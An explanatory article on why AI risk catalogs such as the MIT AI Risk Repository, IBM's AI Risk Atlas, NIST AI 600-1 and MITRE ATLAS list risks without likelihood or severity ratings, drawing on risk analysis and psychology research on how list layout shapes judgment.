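# AI risk catalogs without likelihood or severity ratings

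## What AI risk catalogs record and what they leave out

An AI risk catalog lists things that could go wrong with artificial intelligence, usually by category. Universities, standards bodies, security organizations and companies publish these catalogs, and people who build, audit or regulate AI systems use them to check for dangers they have overlooked. The best-known catalogs are unweighted, meaning they do not rate how likely each harm is or how large it would be. Critics say this puts an insulting chatbot reply on the same level as a biological attack. Curators answer that a catalog exists to identify risks, and that rating them is a separate and contested task.

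The main example is the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database that Peter Slattery, Alexander Saeri and eight co-authors first released in August 2024 with 777 entries from 43 published frameworks. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) describes the method, and its 2025 revision counts 1,612 entries from 65 documents. The version published in the journal *Patterns* in 2026 counts 1,725 entries from 74 frameworks.

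These totals count the categories and subcategories that the team copied from documents classifying AI risks. A broad heading such as "Privacy risks" makes one entry, and a narrower heading about leaks of sensitive information makes another, so the total depends on how finely each document divides its subject. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which maintains the repository, reports in its *Repository Update* (2025) that thirteen frameworks added about 300 entries in December 2024 and nine added about 600 in April 2025. That is roughly 23 entries per framework in the first batch and 67 in the second, but the increase doesn't mean that AI became three times as dangerous.

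The share of entries in each category is no better a guide to danger, because it measures what authors write about. Even as a measure of that, it can give a different ranking from the share of documents that mention each category. The repository sorts its entries into 24 subdomains. In the 2025 revision, the subdomain for toxic content held 8 percent of all entries, and the one for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm held 5 percent. But 33 percent of the documents mentioned toxic content, while 57 percent mentioned cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm.

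Slattery and colleagues also used selection rules that favored naming risks over measuring them. They left out documents that discussed the consequences of AI without specifying risks. They also left out documents about how an organization can assess risks, since they were looking for classifications.

### One entry, field by field

The "CBRN" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) entry is an example of what the repository keeps. It comes from a paper by Ze Shen Chin of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The MIT team added the paper in December 2025. PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes public data on AI security, displays the entry on its *CBRN* page.

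Each entry in the repository lists the source paper's title and authors, along with a quotation and its page number. The quotation here describes threats that could cause "harm to a large number of people" and attributes them to "misuse of capable models with a direct pathway to harm."

Three further fields describe the cause. The first is entity, which can be human, AI or other. This entry has "human" because a person decides to carry out the attack. The coders chose "intentional" for intent, meaning that the harm is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. They chose "post-deployment" for timing, meaning that the harm occurs after developers have trained the model and put it into use. The coders followed the source's presentation in all three fields and added no judgment of their own. The team kept this rule for later additions, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Updates*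 (2024).

The last field places the entry in subdomain 4.2, "Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm". (The repository's current web page numbers the same subdomain 4.3, which can confuse anyone who looks it up.)

No field gives the probability or size of a harm. Likelihood is the probability that a stated harm occurs within a stated period and under stated conditions. The timing field comes closest to recording this, but "post-deployment" gives only a stage in a product's life, not a period. Severity, meaning how large the harm is if it occurs, appears only in the wording of the quotation, where "a large number of people" could mean hundreds or millions.

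The original paper, Chin's *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), contains more information on severity than the catalog entry. It gives the consequence of this risk as "Mass injury and loss of lives" and illustrates the word "catastrophic" with several million fatalities. Both could have gone in a severity field, but the MIT team's extraction template had no column for them, so the entry omits them. A likelihood field would probably have stayed empty, because Chin chose to map the path from hazard (a model with CBRN capabilities) to event (the release of an agent) to consequence without quantifying it.

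A much milder entry has the same layout. PromptRiskDB's *Violation of social norms* page reproduces a record about language models that learn from internet text and may then share information in ways that breach the norms of a particular setting. It is listed under subdomain 1.2, "Exposure to toxic content", and its timing is also "post-deployment". The two records have different quotations and category codes, but neither includes a rating of the risk's importance.

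A risk's subdomain doesn't indicate its severity either. Subdomain 1.2 covers all the harms of toxic content, which Slattery and colleagues describe as ranging from a moment of discomfort to significant and lasting psychological, social or physical consequences.

MIT collects ratings in other datasets. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's incident tracker grades the severity of harm in reported AI incidents across ten categories, and a 2025 expert survey rated 24 AI risks. The initiative directs users to the repository to learn which risks exist and to the survey to learn which matter most. *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* (Michaels, Saeri and Slattery, 2026) presents a tool that connects several of the datasets through the shared subdomains, so that users can see entries next to incidents of the same kind. The paper calls this co-location. An incident's severity grade does not carry over to any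 entry, and readers are left to draw the connections themselves.

### Other catalogs

Three other widely used catalogs have the same gap. IBM's AI Risk Atlas lists risks from AI models, mainly for organizations that use them. IBM's *AI Atlas Nexus Quickstart*, a guide to software that pools 556 risks from the Atlas and several other catalogs, shows complete records. An Atlas record has a name, a description, dates, a group, a sentence or two on why the risk matters (the "concern"), and a label for whether the risk is specific to generative AI or amplified by it. The concern for environmental impact mentions carbon emissions and water use but gives no quantities.

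The public version of an Atlas entry can add an example. IBM's *Toxic output risk for AI* page cites press coverage of Microsoft's Bing chatbot insulting its users. Such an example shows that a harm has happened at least once, but it does not provide a base rate, which is how often that kind of event has happened.

IBM's software also links entries across catalogs. A link can show that one entry matches another exactly or closely, is broader or narrower than it, or is related to it, but not that one risk is worse or more likely than another.

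The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published a profile of generative AI risks, AI 600-1. In the version IBM imports, each risk has a name, a description and a set of codes for recommended actions. The entry on dangerous, violent or hateful content has thirty such codes, so a company can learn a good deal from it about what to do, but not whether to address this risk before others.

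MITRE ATLAS, a catalog of techniques for attacking AI systems from the American nonprofit MITRE, comes closest to recording likelihood. The copies of its entries in PromptRiskDB's *AI Security Reference* have an "evidence level" such as "feasible". That is useful to a security team, but a feasible attack may never be carried out.

| Catalog | What an entry records | Likelihood | Severity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
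| MIT AI Risk Repository | Source, quotation, entity, intent, timing, subdomain | None | None |
| IBM AI Risk Atlas | Description, reason for concern, link to generative AI, matches in other catalogs | None | None |
| NIST AI 600-1 | Description, recommended actions | None | None |
| MITRE ATLAS | Attack technique, related defenses, evidence level | None (the evidence level is not a probability) | None |

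### What risk analysts mean by risk

In risk analysis, the word "risk" normally covers more than these catalogs record. Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick, two American engineers who worked on nuclear safety, gave a definition in *On the Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981) that analysts still use. To describe a risk, they argued, is to answer three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? A full answer takes the form of a set of triplets:

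$$R = \{\langle s_i, p_i, x_i \rangle\}, \quad i = 1, \dots, N$$

Here $s_i$ is a scenario, $p_i$ is its likelihood and $x_i$ is the harm it would cause. An AI risk catalog lists the scenarios but gives no values for $p_i$ or $x_i$.

A catalog entry often supplies only part of a scenario. Kaplan and Garrick describe a scenario as a course of events that leads to some outcome. The CBRN entry roughly qualifies, because it involves someone misusing a capable model and many people coming to harm. But the repository also has subdomains for governance failure, competition between developers and lack of transparency. These conditions make it easier for many different harms to occur, and a reader would have to complete the scenario before asking how likely it is or how many people it would hurt.

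Official definitions of risk also include both likelihood and severity. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, its general guidance for organizations that develop or use AI, defines risk as a "composite measure of an event's probability" of occurring and "the magnitude or degree of the consequences". Article 3 of the EU AI Act also defines risk by combining how probable a harm is with how severe it would be. NIST's catalog of generative AI risks, however, does not give the likelihood or severity of the risks it lists.

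Slattery and colleagues found that only eight of the 65 documents behind the MIT repository explicitly defined risk. Six of the eight combined likelihood with consequences, much as NIST and the EU do. Of the other two, one defined risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and the other as the product of hazard, exposure and vulnerability.

For the repository itself, the team used a looser definition from the Society for Risk Analysis, a professional body, which defines risk as the "possibility of an unfortunate occurrence", in this case one associated with developing or deploying AI. Under this definition, any such occurrence counts as a risk if it could happen, so an entry is complete without numbers. A critic who calls the same entry unfinished is applying the stricter definition. Part of the disagreement over unweighted catalogs is therefore about what "risk" means, but even if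 everyone agreed on a definition, they still wouldn't know which entries deserve attention first.

### Expected harm

Analysts who want one figure for a risk often calculate its expected harm. They multiply the size of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results:

$$E[H] = \sum_i p_i x_i$$

Two invented risks show how expected harm is calculated. A company's customer service chatbot has a 50 percent chance of granting mistaken refunds in the coming year, which would cost \$2 million. The expected harm is 0.5 × \$2 million, or \$1 million. The second risk is an AI-assisted attack on a payment network, with a 1 percent chance of causing a brief outage that costs \$100 million and a 0.1 percent chance of causing a collapse that costs \$10 billion. The outage contributes \$1 million and the collapse \$10 million, for an expected harm of \$11 million. The attack is far less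 likely than the refunds to cause a loss, but its expected harm is eleven times as large.

The result depends heavily on the chance of collapse, the smallest number in the calculation. If that chance is 0.001 percent instead of 0.1 percent, the collapse contributes only \$100,000 and the total for the attack falls to \$1.1 million, almost the same as for the refunds. An unweighted catalog would list both risks the same way under either assumption.

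Even when expected harm is calculated correctly, it can make a rare disaster look the same as a frequent nuisance. For this reason, Kaplan and Garrick objected to defining risk as probability times consequence and preferred to keep the whole set of triplets. In the second version of the example, the two risks have nearly equal expected harm, but a company can pay for \$2 million in mistaken refunds every other year and stay in business, while a \$10 billion collapse could bankrupt it the first time.

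## How a list without ratings still shapes priorities

Nobody can work on 1,725 risks at once. A company that opens the MIT repository has a limited budget and a limited staff, so it has to take up some entries and leave others. The flattening critique holds that people in this position end up treating very unequal risks as equals. The argument runs as follows:

1. Readers of a risk catalog have to divide limited money, staff and attention among the risks.
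2. The catalog has no ratings of likelihood or severity.
3. Readers therefore fall back on what they can see. They give every entry the same weight, or they assume that a category with many entries matters more than a category with few.
4. Neither habit follows expected harm.
5. Harms that authors describe often and in fine detail therefore get too much attention, and rare disasters with few entries get too little.

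Organizations clearly need to choose which risks to address. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which reports a survey of 272 experts, cites NIST's advice that organizations triage their risks because resources are finite and some risks are more severe than others. It also cites ISO 31000, an international risk management standard, which recommends ranking risks by impact weighted by likelihood and then allocating effort in proportion to expected harm. The claim about what readers do when they find no ratings is doubtful, because they could bring their own view of which risks matter and use the catalog only to look things up.

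Most published criticism of unrated catalogs comes from curators and from risk analysts writing about their field in general. Slattery and colleagues list the missing ratings among their repository's limitations, and BigDATAwire's news report on the launch, *MIT Releases a Comprehensive Repository of AI Risks* (2024), repeated the point. The survey paper says few people have tried to rank AI risks systematically, which is a criticism of the lack of ranking work more than of the existing catalogs.

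### Counts as a yardstick

Some researchers use the repository's categories and counts as a benchmark. *Regulating AI* (2026), which examines reports by AI committees in US states, compares the percentage of reports that mention a risk with the percentage of the repository's source documents that mention it. This is a sound way to find where legislators and researchers discuss different risks. It can't show whose priorities are better, and a state that changed its agenda to match the literature would repeat any overemphasis or neglect in it.

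*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) maps the risks that OpenAI has chosen to evaluate onto the 24 subdomains. A map like this doesn't show which empty subdomains matter more, so a developer that put all its effort into preventing mass-casualty attacks would leave most subdomains empty and could look more negligent than one that did a little about every risk.

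Coverage percentages also give every subdomain equal weight. In an interview for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *MIT Researchers Create an AI Risk Repository* (2024), Slattery said the key finding was that the average framework covered only 34 percent of the subdomains and that even the broadest covered only 70 percent. Each subdomain adds about four percentage points to such a score, whether it includes profanity or biological weapons.

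Other readers treat a low count as a reason to give a risk more attention, which is the opposite of the effect predicted in the flattening critique. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and AI safety, calls the repository especially useful for finding underrepresented risks, such as AI welfare and rights. Slattery and colleagues found this subject in 3 percent of documents and called it underexplored. They may well be right, but judging whether 3 percent is too little requires knowing how much attention the risk deserves, which the count doesn't show.

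### Ten entries, two risks

The number of entries about a risk can be a very misleading guide to its size. In a hypothetical catalog of ten entries, eight describe the same kind of biased output in slightly different words, with a combined expected loss of \$80 million a year. The other two describe a single attack that has a 1 percent chance of happening each year and would cost \$100 billion, so its expected loss is \$1 billion a year.

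| | Biased output | Attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected loss per year | \$80 million | \$1 billion |
| Share of total expected loss | 7% | 93% |
| Share of the ten entries | 80% | 20% |
| Share of entries after merging the eight into one | 33% | 67% |

The biased output looks four times as important as the attack if readers count entries, but its expected loss is less than a tenth as large. If an editor then merges the eight near-duplicate bias entries into one, the bias drops from 80 percent of the list to 33 percent, even though the risks themselves haven't changed.

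If risk $i$ has $n_i$ entries and an expected loss of $E_i$, its share of the list is $n_i / \sum_j n_j$ and its share of the total expected loss is $E_i / \sum_j E_j$. These shares are equal for every risk only if each entry represents the same expected loss. In the ten-entry list, each bias entry represents \$10 million a year and each attack entry represents \$500 million.

A team that divides its effort by count is in effect guessing at likelihood. Suppose the team means to follow the ISO advice and spend in proportion to expected harm, and it spends 80 percent of its budget on the bias. That split would be correct if the attack had an expected loss of \$20 million a year, which means a yearly chance of 0.02 percent instead of 1 percent. After the merge, the team would spend two-thirds of its budget on the attack, which would be correct if the yearly chance were 0.16 percent. The editor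 has therefore multiplied the implied probability of the attack by eight by tidying the list.

Expected loss alone doesn't determine how a team should spend its budget either. If the biased output has a cheap fix and the attack doesn't, the team may be right to start with the bias. But that decision depends on the cost of the fix, which the team can't learn from the number of entries.

In the MIT repository, a risk's weight can differ greatly depending on whether a reader counts entries or documents, as it did for toxic content and cyberattacks. In the 2025 revision, unfair discrimination accounts for 6 percent of entries and appears in 63 percent of documents. Multi-agent risks, which arise when several AI systems interact, account for 3 percent of entries and appear in 5 percent of documents. Discrimination would therefore get twice the weight of multi-agent risks if the reader counted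 entries, and about twelve times the weight if the reader counted documents.

### How the layout of a list changes judgment

The number of entries in a list can influence readers even if they don't count them. Psychologists have studied this effect since the 1970s, starting with fault trees. These diagrams sort the ways a system can fail into branches, much as a catalog sorts risks into categories.

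In one of the classic experiments in *Fault Trees* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed experienced mechanics a tree of reasons why a car might not start. Its seven main branches included the battery, the ignition system, the fuel system, vandalism and "all other problems". The mechanics imagined 100 cars that wouldn't start and estimated how many failures belonged to each branch. Another group saw the tree with three main branches missing. If these mechanics had noticed the gap, they would have moved all the failures from the missing branches to "all other problems".

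People were quite insensitive to what the researchers had left out of the tree. They also judged a branch to be more important when the researchers presented it as two separate branches, though adding detail to the tree had only small effects. If the same holds for a risk catalog, dividing one risk into two entries will make it seem bigger, while writing a longer description of it will change little.

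In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) later tested three explanations for why people make too little allowance for missing branches. People may fail to think of causes that aren't in front of them, be unsure which causes belong under which heading, or trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* compared experts with laymen and found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased by the missing branches, but still didn't correct for them fully.

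Fischhoff's result about splitting branches is an example of what psychologists call partition dependence, in which people's estimates depend on how the possibilities are divided. Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich demonstrated it in 2003 by wording questions about the same event differently. One version asked for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the week, which suggests two possibilities, yes or no. The other asked for the probability that the hottest day would be Sunday, which suggests seven. *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025) reports the original results. When the wording drew attention to all the possibilities, 49 percent of participants divided the probability equally among them, compared with 19 percent of those who saw the yes-or-no wording. In another experiment, participants read part of a recommendation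 letter and estimated a job candidate's chance of success. The median estimate was 40 percent with the yes-or-no wording and 23 percent with wording that brought the other candidates to mind.

In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, Fox and Clemen (2005) extended the finding to the methods professional risk analysts use to collect probabilities from experts. Across five studies, people's estimates leaned toward equal probabilities for whatever categories the analyst had listed. Fox and Clemen suggest that people start by giving every category the same chance and then adjust too little for what they know. The bias was weaker in people who knew the subject better, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

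A weighted average gives a simplified picture of this process:

$$p_i = \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{n} + (1 - \lambda) \cdot b_i$$

Here $n$ is the number of categories, $b_i$ is the probability a person would give category $i$ after full consideration, and $\lambda$ is the weight that remains on the equal starting point. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.4 and a person would, after full consideration, give cyberattacks a 10 percent chance of causing a company's next serious AI incident. If cyberattacks are one of three categories, this person's estimate is 19 percent. If the analyst splits cyberattacks into two categories, making four in all, the two estimates add up to 26 percent. Someone who knew enough to ignore the starting point would have a $\lambda$ of zero and answer 10 percent both times.

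Catalog users often have to divide money as well as estimate probabilities, and researchers have found similar effects there. Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, found that people gave different amounts to the same beneficiaries depending on how the researchers had grouped them. The effect was smaller among people with relevant experience or strong preferences. Xing, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Partition Dependence in Financial Aid Distribution to Income Categories*, followed up by asking people to divide financial aid among income groups. According to Williams (2020), the grouping still had a strong effect when the researchers emphasized that it was arbitrary and showed participants both possible groupings. So if a catalog's curator warns that its categories don't indicate importance, readers may believe the warning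 and still be influenced by the categories.

Ding and Feldman repeated four of the 2003 experiments with 603 Americans and mostly confirmed the results, but found weaker effects. One of the exceptions matters here because it was the only one of the four experiments in which people made a choice instead of an estimate. In the original, 23 percent of participants took a risky option under one wording and 11 percent under the other. Ding and Feldman found no consistent support for that difference. One attempt to repeat another well-known demonstration, in which people choose sweets from several bowls, failed, and another succeeded.

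None of these experiments used a list of AI risks, so we can only infer how strongly a catalog's layout influences its readers. The probability studies also used categories that didn't overlap and required answers that added up to 100 percent, whereas catalog entries overlap heavily and nobody asks readers to assign them probabilities that do. But the effect is strongest where people know least, and few readers of an AI risk catalog know much about the probability of an AI-assisted attack on a power grid. An engineer who fixes biased outputs every week can probably ignore the number of entries on bias, but has less knowledge to rely on when judging rare catastrophes.

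### Whether catastrophic risks crowd out present harms

People who make the flattening critique mostly worry that minor harms will distract from catastrophic ones. Many critics of AI companies worry about the opposite, that talk of catastrophe distracts from harms people already suffer. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how the public debates extreme risks, discusses a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". On this view, an unweighted list does damage by placing speculative disasters next to documented discrimination.

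Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this worry in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. Participants in the main groups each read five news headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that style would not differ between groups. Between them, the experiments measured what participants thought AI could cause, how likely they thought various outcomes were within ten years, and how large they expected the impact to be.

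As expected, the headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause it, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment, which had 3,000 American participants, and by 0.25 points in the third, which had 4,800. Ratings of immediate harms also rose slightly in the first experiment, by 0.18 points, although they should have fallen if worries compete.

The best evidence for crowding out came from the second experiment, which had 1,500 participants each in the United States and the United Kingdom. The existential headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of hypotheses, this result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). Hoes and Gilardi ran the third experiment, with a larger sample, partly to check results like this one. It found a rise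 of 0.11 points instead of a drop, which could easily be chance.

Participants in the third experiment also thought immediate harms were much more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. This flattened the difference in severity even though the researchers had asked for ratings. A ten-point scale may leave too little room to separate the loss of many jobs from the loss of most human lives, or participants may have used the top of the scale for anything that sounded serious.

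There is little evidence that concern about some AI risks crowds out public concern about others. Gilardi told the University of Zurich's news service that the debate shouldn't be "either-or". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the study, goes further, arguing that people should generally assume claims of distraction to be false. The experiments can't support so broad a claim, because participants could rate every harm as serious, while a company with ten safety engineers can't assign all ten to every risk. The experiments also measured how a few headlines affected members of the public, whereas a regulator may work from the same catalog for years.

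They provide even less reassurance about the flattening critique, which concerns attention moving away from catastrophic risks. There is some reason to expect this shift. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), writing for organizations that want more public engagement with AI policy, argue from message tests that hearing about jobs, relationships and mental health makes people more concerned about AI than hearing about extinction does. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to connect extinction with their own lives. If so, readers who supply their own weights may favor the harms that are easiest to picture, and a catalog without ratings would not correct them.

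### The checklist reply

Defenders of unweighted catalogs answer that a checklist exists to stop people from forgetting things, and that listing two items doesn't imply they are equally important. A pilot's checklist can include both the fuel level and the cabin lights without anyone concluding that a dark cabin is as dangerous as an empty tank. Neil Thompson, who heads the MIT group behind the repository, described it to BigDATAwire as "a comprehensive checklist" for understanding the breadth of potential risks.

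The fault-tree experiments give this reply considerable support. Even expert mechanics didn't make up for the branches missing from the tree they saw. Slattery similarly warned in his 2024 interview that people who consult one or two AI risk frameworks may believe they have the full picture while having significant blind spots. If readers can't be relied on to notice omissions, a long list protects them from a mistake they probably wouldn't catch themselves. Leaving out small or unlikely risks to save space would make that mistake more common.

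A pilot doesn't have to prioritize the items on a preflight checklist, because there is time to check them all before takeoff. Likewise, an AI catalog doesn't need ratings when a team can consider every item, or when the team uses the catalog only to collect candidate risks and then rates them itself. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' published safety plans, describes a company that identifies potential risks from its models and then assesses "the likelihood and severity of potential harms" for its business customers. The assessors gave the company 75 percent for prioritizing severe and probable risks, but zero for defining a method of risk modeling. They also asked it to publish more detail on its scores. The company therefore does rate its risks, but outsiders can't easily check the ratings.

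The reply is much weaker when people use the list itself as a measure. Thompson also told BigDATAwire that his team wanted to notice if everyone focused on one type of risk while overlooking "others of similar importance". The team can find an overlooked risk with a checklist, but it needs ratings to judge whether that risk is as important as the ones getting attention.

At ten minutes per entry, one person would need about 290 hours, or seven working weeks, to go through all 1,725 entries in the MIT repository. A small company is more likely to read part of the list or work from the 24 subdomains, so its priorities will depend partly on how the curators arranged the entries.

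## Why curators do not rate the risks they list

Four experts and potential users reviewed a draft of the MIT repository's scheme for classifying causes, and one suggested recording severity and probability because both are highly relevant to policy. Slattery and colleagues mention the suggestion in an appendix to their 2025 revision and call it an opportunity for future work.

In the main text of that revision, they write that the database does not convey the impact or likelihood of risks. They warn that including a risk does not mean endorsing its "framing or significance". They describe the whole work as a catalog and not an argument that some risks matter more than others, and say it "cannot, and will not," settle disagreements about how to prioritize.

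In context, these lines are more modest than the principled refusal to rank risks they resemble when quoted together. The line about endorsement ends a passage on copying errors. One person extracted each risk and one person coded it, and they may have misread ambiguous sources. In the authors' example, writers who hold developers responsible for bias often use phrases like "the model generates", and the coders, who followed the wording, recorded the AI system as the cause. So the authors were mostly declining responsibility for other people's phrasing. The line about impact and likelihood belongs to a list of simplifications, which also mentions that the database ignores interactions between risks. The authors invite others to add what is missing.

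Slattery and colleagues changed these passages for the 2026 version in *Patterns*. They now write that they "could not capture risk likelihood, severity, or interactions between risks", and describe this as a tradeoff of trying to include every risk. The main text no longer has the warning about endorsement or the contrast between a catalog and an argument. It adds a call for research on how severe and how likely the listed risks are, so that people can choose among risks and among ways to control them. The cuts may mean little, since a journal article has less room than a preprint of more than 80 pages. The added call is harder to explain by length, and in it the team treats the missing ratings as a gap that someone should fill.

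The only reason the MIT team states is its database's breadth, which doesn't explain much because a database can hold 1,725 entries and still have a severity column. Another catalog's authors say they left out a ranking because importance depends on context. The remaining reasons are inferences from the MIT team's methods and from the problems it had when it later asked experts for ratings.

### Fidelity to the source documents

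The MIT team's rule of recording each risk as its source presents it comes from grounded theory, a research method that builds categories from the material instead of imposing them on it. Adding severity scores would have mixed the team's opinions with those of its sources, and users might not have been able to tell them apart. Copying scores from the sources would also have been difficult, because most of the documents never define risk, so "high risk" could mean a high probability in one and a large harm in another.

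A separate, labeled column would solve the first problem, and the team already adds its own judgments to the database. When it coded the causes of the 1,725 entries, it discarded 87 that didn't fit its definition of risk. It also placed each risk that spans several subdomains in the one it considered most relevant. AI-generated disinformation, for example, could go under misinformation or malicious use.

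Being faithful to the sources would mean recording the ratings they contain. The MIT team left out the severity information in Chin's paper, and also a simpler kind of rating from one of the repository's main sources. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) describes 21 risks and marks each as "observed" or "anticipated", depending on whether it had already occurred. The 2022 version of the taxonomy, which Slattery and colleagues reproduce in an appendix, has ten observed risks and ten anticipated ones. The MIT team used that version as the starting point for its subdomains but did not keep the labels.

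Weidinger and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI company DeepMind, went no further than these labels because they wanted to organize the risks, and they wrote that a full ethical evaluation would also have to weigh the benefits of language models. A decision about whether to release a model does require weighing its benefits, but people can estimate how much harm a risk would cause without knowing them.

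### Severity that depends on sector and use

*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) lists 13 categories of large-scale risk in alphabetical order, which few readers will mistake for a ranking. Its authors say they did not order the risks by severity or likelihood because relative importance may vary across contexts and over time. They call the work purely descriptive and don't evaluate whether any of the risks is plausible.

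The severity of many listed risks depends on context. A chatbot that leaks customer records will usually do more damage in a hospital than in a restaurant. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* rated health care as highly vulnerable to loss of privacy and gave accommodation and food services lower ratings for most risks. *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (2023) offers structured cards that a team can use to assess a language model's risks in a particular deployment.

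A company quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* rated the severity of one harm as medium to high and said the exact level depends on what kind of weakness the AI introduces and what data the customer holds. Curators could also give a range for a risk whose severity varies and name the conditions that change it, or they could rate the risk separately for each sector.

The argument from context is also much weaker for harms that spread beyond the organization using the system. An engineered pandemic would kill people in every sector, whichever company's model helped cause it. Variation across sectors is therefore a better reason to omit ratings from a catalog of product failures than from a list of systemic risks. Variation over time is a reason to omit them from both, because a new model can make an attack easier within months.

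### Missing base rates and false precision

An estimate of likelihood usually starts from a base rate, and many AI risks don't have one because nothing like them has happened yet. For harms that have happened, the counts are incomplete. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, had more than 3,000 instances of harm or near-harm by the repository's 2025 revision. But most incidents of harm from AI go unreported, according to Thompson's *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management*, a slide presentation for NIST.

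Underreporting would distort comparisons if it affected some harms more than others. Suppose a database contains 50 cases of fraud and 50 privacy leaks. If half of all frauds reach the database but only one leak in twenty does, the true totals are 100 frauds and 1,000 leaks. A curator who relied on the reports would rate the two harms as equally likely.

Some of the most serious risks have the least data. Respondents to the expert survey disagreed more about dangerous capabilities, power centralization and misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with human ones) than about risks with precedents, such as cybercrime. If a curator rated only the risks with good data, many potential catastrophes would be left blank, and readers might take a blank for a low rating.

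Even the simple labels that Weidinger and colleagues use have to be updated. Their 2022 version listed AI-assisted fraud as anticipated, but in 2026 the survey team wrote that deepfake fraud was harming people daily.

A numerical rating can also look more certain than it is. Thompson's slides quote an expert who estimated that AI-enhanced drones had caused between 1,000 and 100,000 additional casualties in the Russia-Ukraine war, a hundredfold range for harm that had already happened. The survey team cautions that its probabilities summarize what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies, and that small changes to its definitions of severity could move a risk above or below the 10 percent line it uses for comparison. Yet the MIT AI Risk Initiative put the claim that 18 of 24 risk domains "carry ≥10% probability of catastrophic outcomes" in a headline on its *Prioritizing the risks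 from Artificial Intelligence* page. The sentence below the headline attributes the figure to experts, but people who read only the headline could easily mistake an opinion for a measurement.

Broad levels make this mistake less likely. On the survey's severity scale, an event that kills between 100 and a million people is "severe". If the drone casualties were deaths, the expert's whole range would fall within that level, so a curator could honestly rate the harm as severe without knowing the number of victims to within a factor of a hundred. False precision is a reason to avoid decimals, but it doesn't rule out rough ratings.

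### Readers who disagree about values

People who agree on the facts about a risk may still disagree about how bad it is. To put different harms on one scale, the survey team had to compare deaths with damage to democracy. In its paper, the team asks how many deaths are equivalent to systematic voter suppression, a question that no amount of data would settle for everyone.

The repository's readers are unlikely to agree on how to rank its risks. Slattery told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that the repository was meant for policymakers, researchers, industry professionals and AI safety experts around the world, and that most of them would need to modify it before it was useful. Such a varied group can agree on categories more easily than on a ranking. If the curators placed extinction above discrimination, or the reverse, some readers might reject the categories along with the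 ranking, and the team would then lose the common vocabulary it set out to create. Slattery and colleagues don't make this argument in full, but they hope that shared terms will clear up "illusory disagreements", in which people use the same word for different things.

The survey's treatment of AI welfare shows how a rating can exclude a disputed concern. The severity scale covered ten areas of harm, none of which included harm to AI systems. The team told experts to adapt the column for human and civil rights, which the experts found difficult. It then left the AI welfare results out of its figures and warned readers not to conclude from the low ratings that the risk is unimportant. *Unmitigated?* (2026), which compares the risks large companies acknowledge with the experts' ratings, omitted AI welfare because of these data problems. The unweighted repository lists AI welfare like any other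 subdomain, but writing the severity scale meant deciding whose suffering to include, and that decision led to the later omission.

Disagreement about values affects only part of a rating, however. Two people who care about privacy to very different degrees can agree on the chance of a leak. Curators can also report deaths, financial losses and damage to rights separately and let readers decide how to weigh them. Similarly, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework lets users set their own risk tolerance, meaning how much risk an organization is ready to bear in pursuit of its goals. But an organization can't apply its tolerance to a risk until it has some idea of how large the risk is.

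### The labor of rating every entry

The survey team kept to 24 categories because a finer breakdown would have asked too much of its experts. Rating each of the repository's 1,725 entries would take far more work. The least-covered subdomain in the survey had 34 raters. If every entry needed that many ratings at five minutes each, the 58,650 ratings would take almost 4,900 hours. That is about 18 hours per round for each of the survey's 272 participants, and the survey had three rounds.

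The ratings would also go out of date. The MIT AI Risk Initiative added about 200 entries in December 2025, and rating them would take another 570 hours on the same assumptions. Experts would have to revisit the older entries as AI systems became more capable.

Much of this work would be unnecessary, because many entries describe the same risk in different words. Experts don't need to rate privacy leaks again for every framework that mentions them. Rating the 24 subdomains avoids this repetition, and a new entry can usually go into an existing subdomain without a new survey. But detail is lost when one rating covers different risks. The survey's category for weapons and cyberattacks, for example, includes both national programs for autonomous weapons and individuals who misuse off-the-shelf AI tools. Labor is a convincing explanation for the lack of ratings on individual entries, but the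 team could have obtained 24 ratings, as it later did through the survey.

### Whether an unrated list is neutral

Curators arguably favor some risks even without rating them, because they decide which documents to include and where one risk ends and another begins. All the reasons above assume that leaving ratings out keeps curators neutral.

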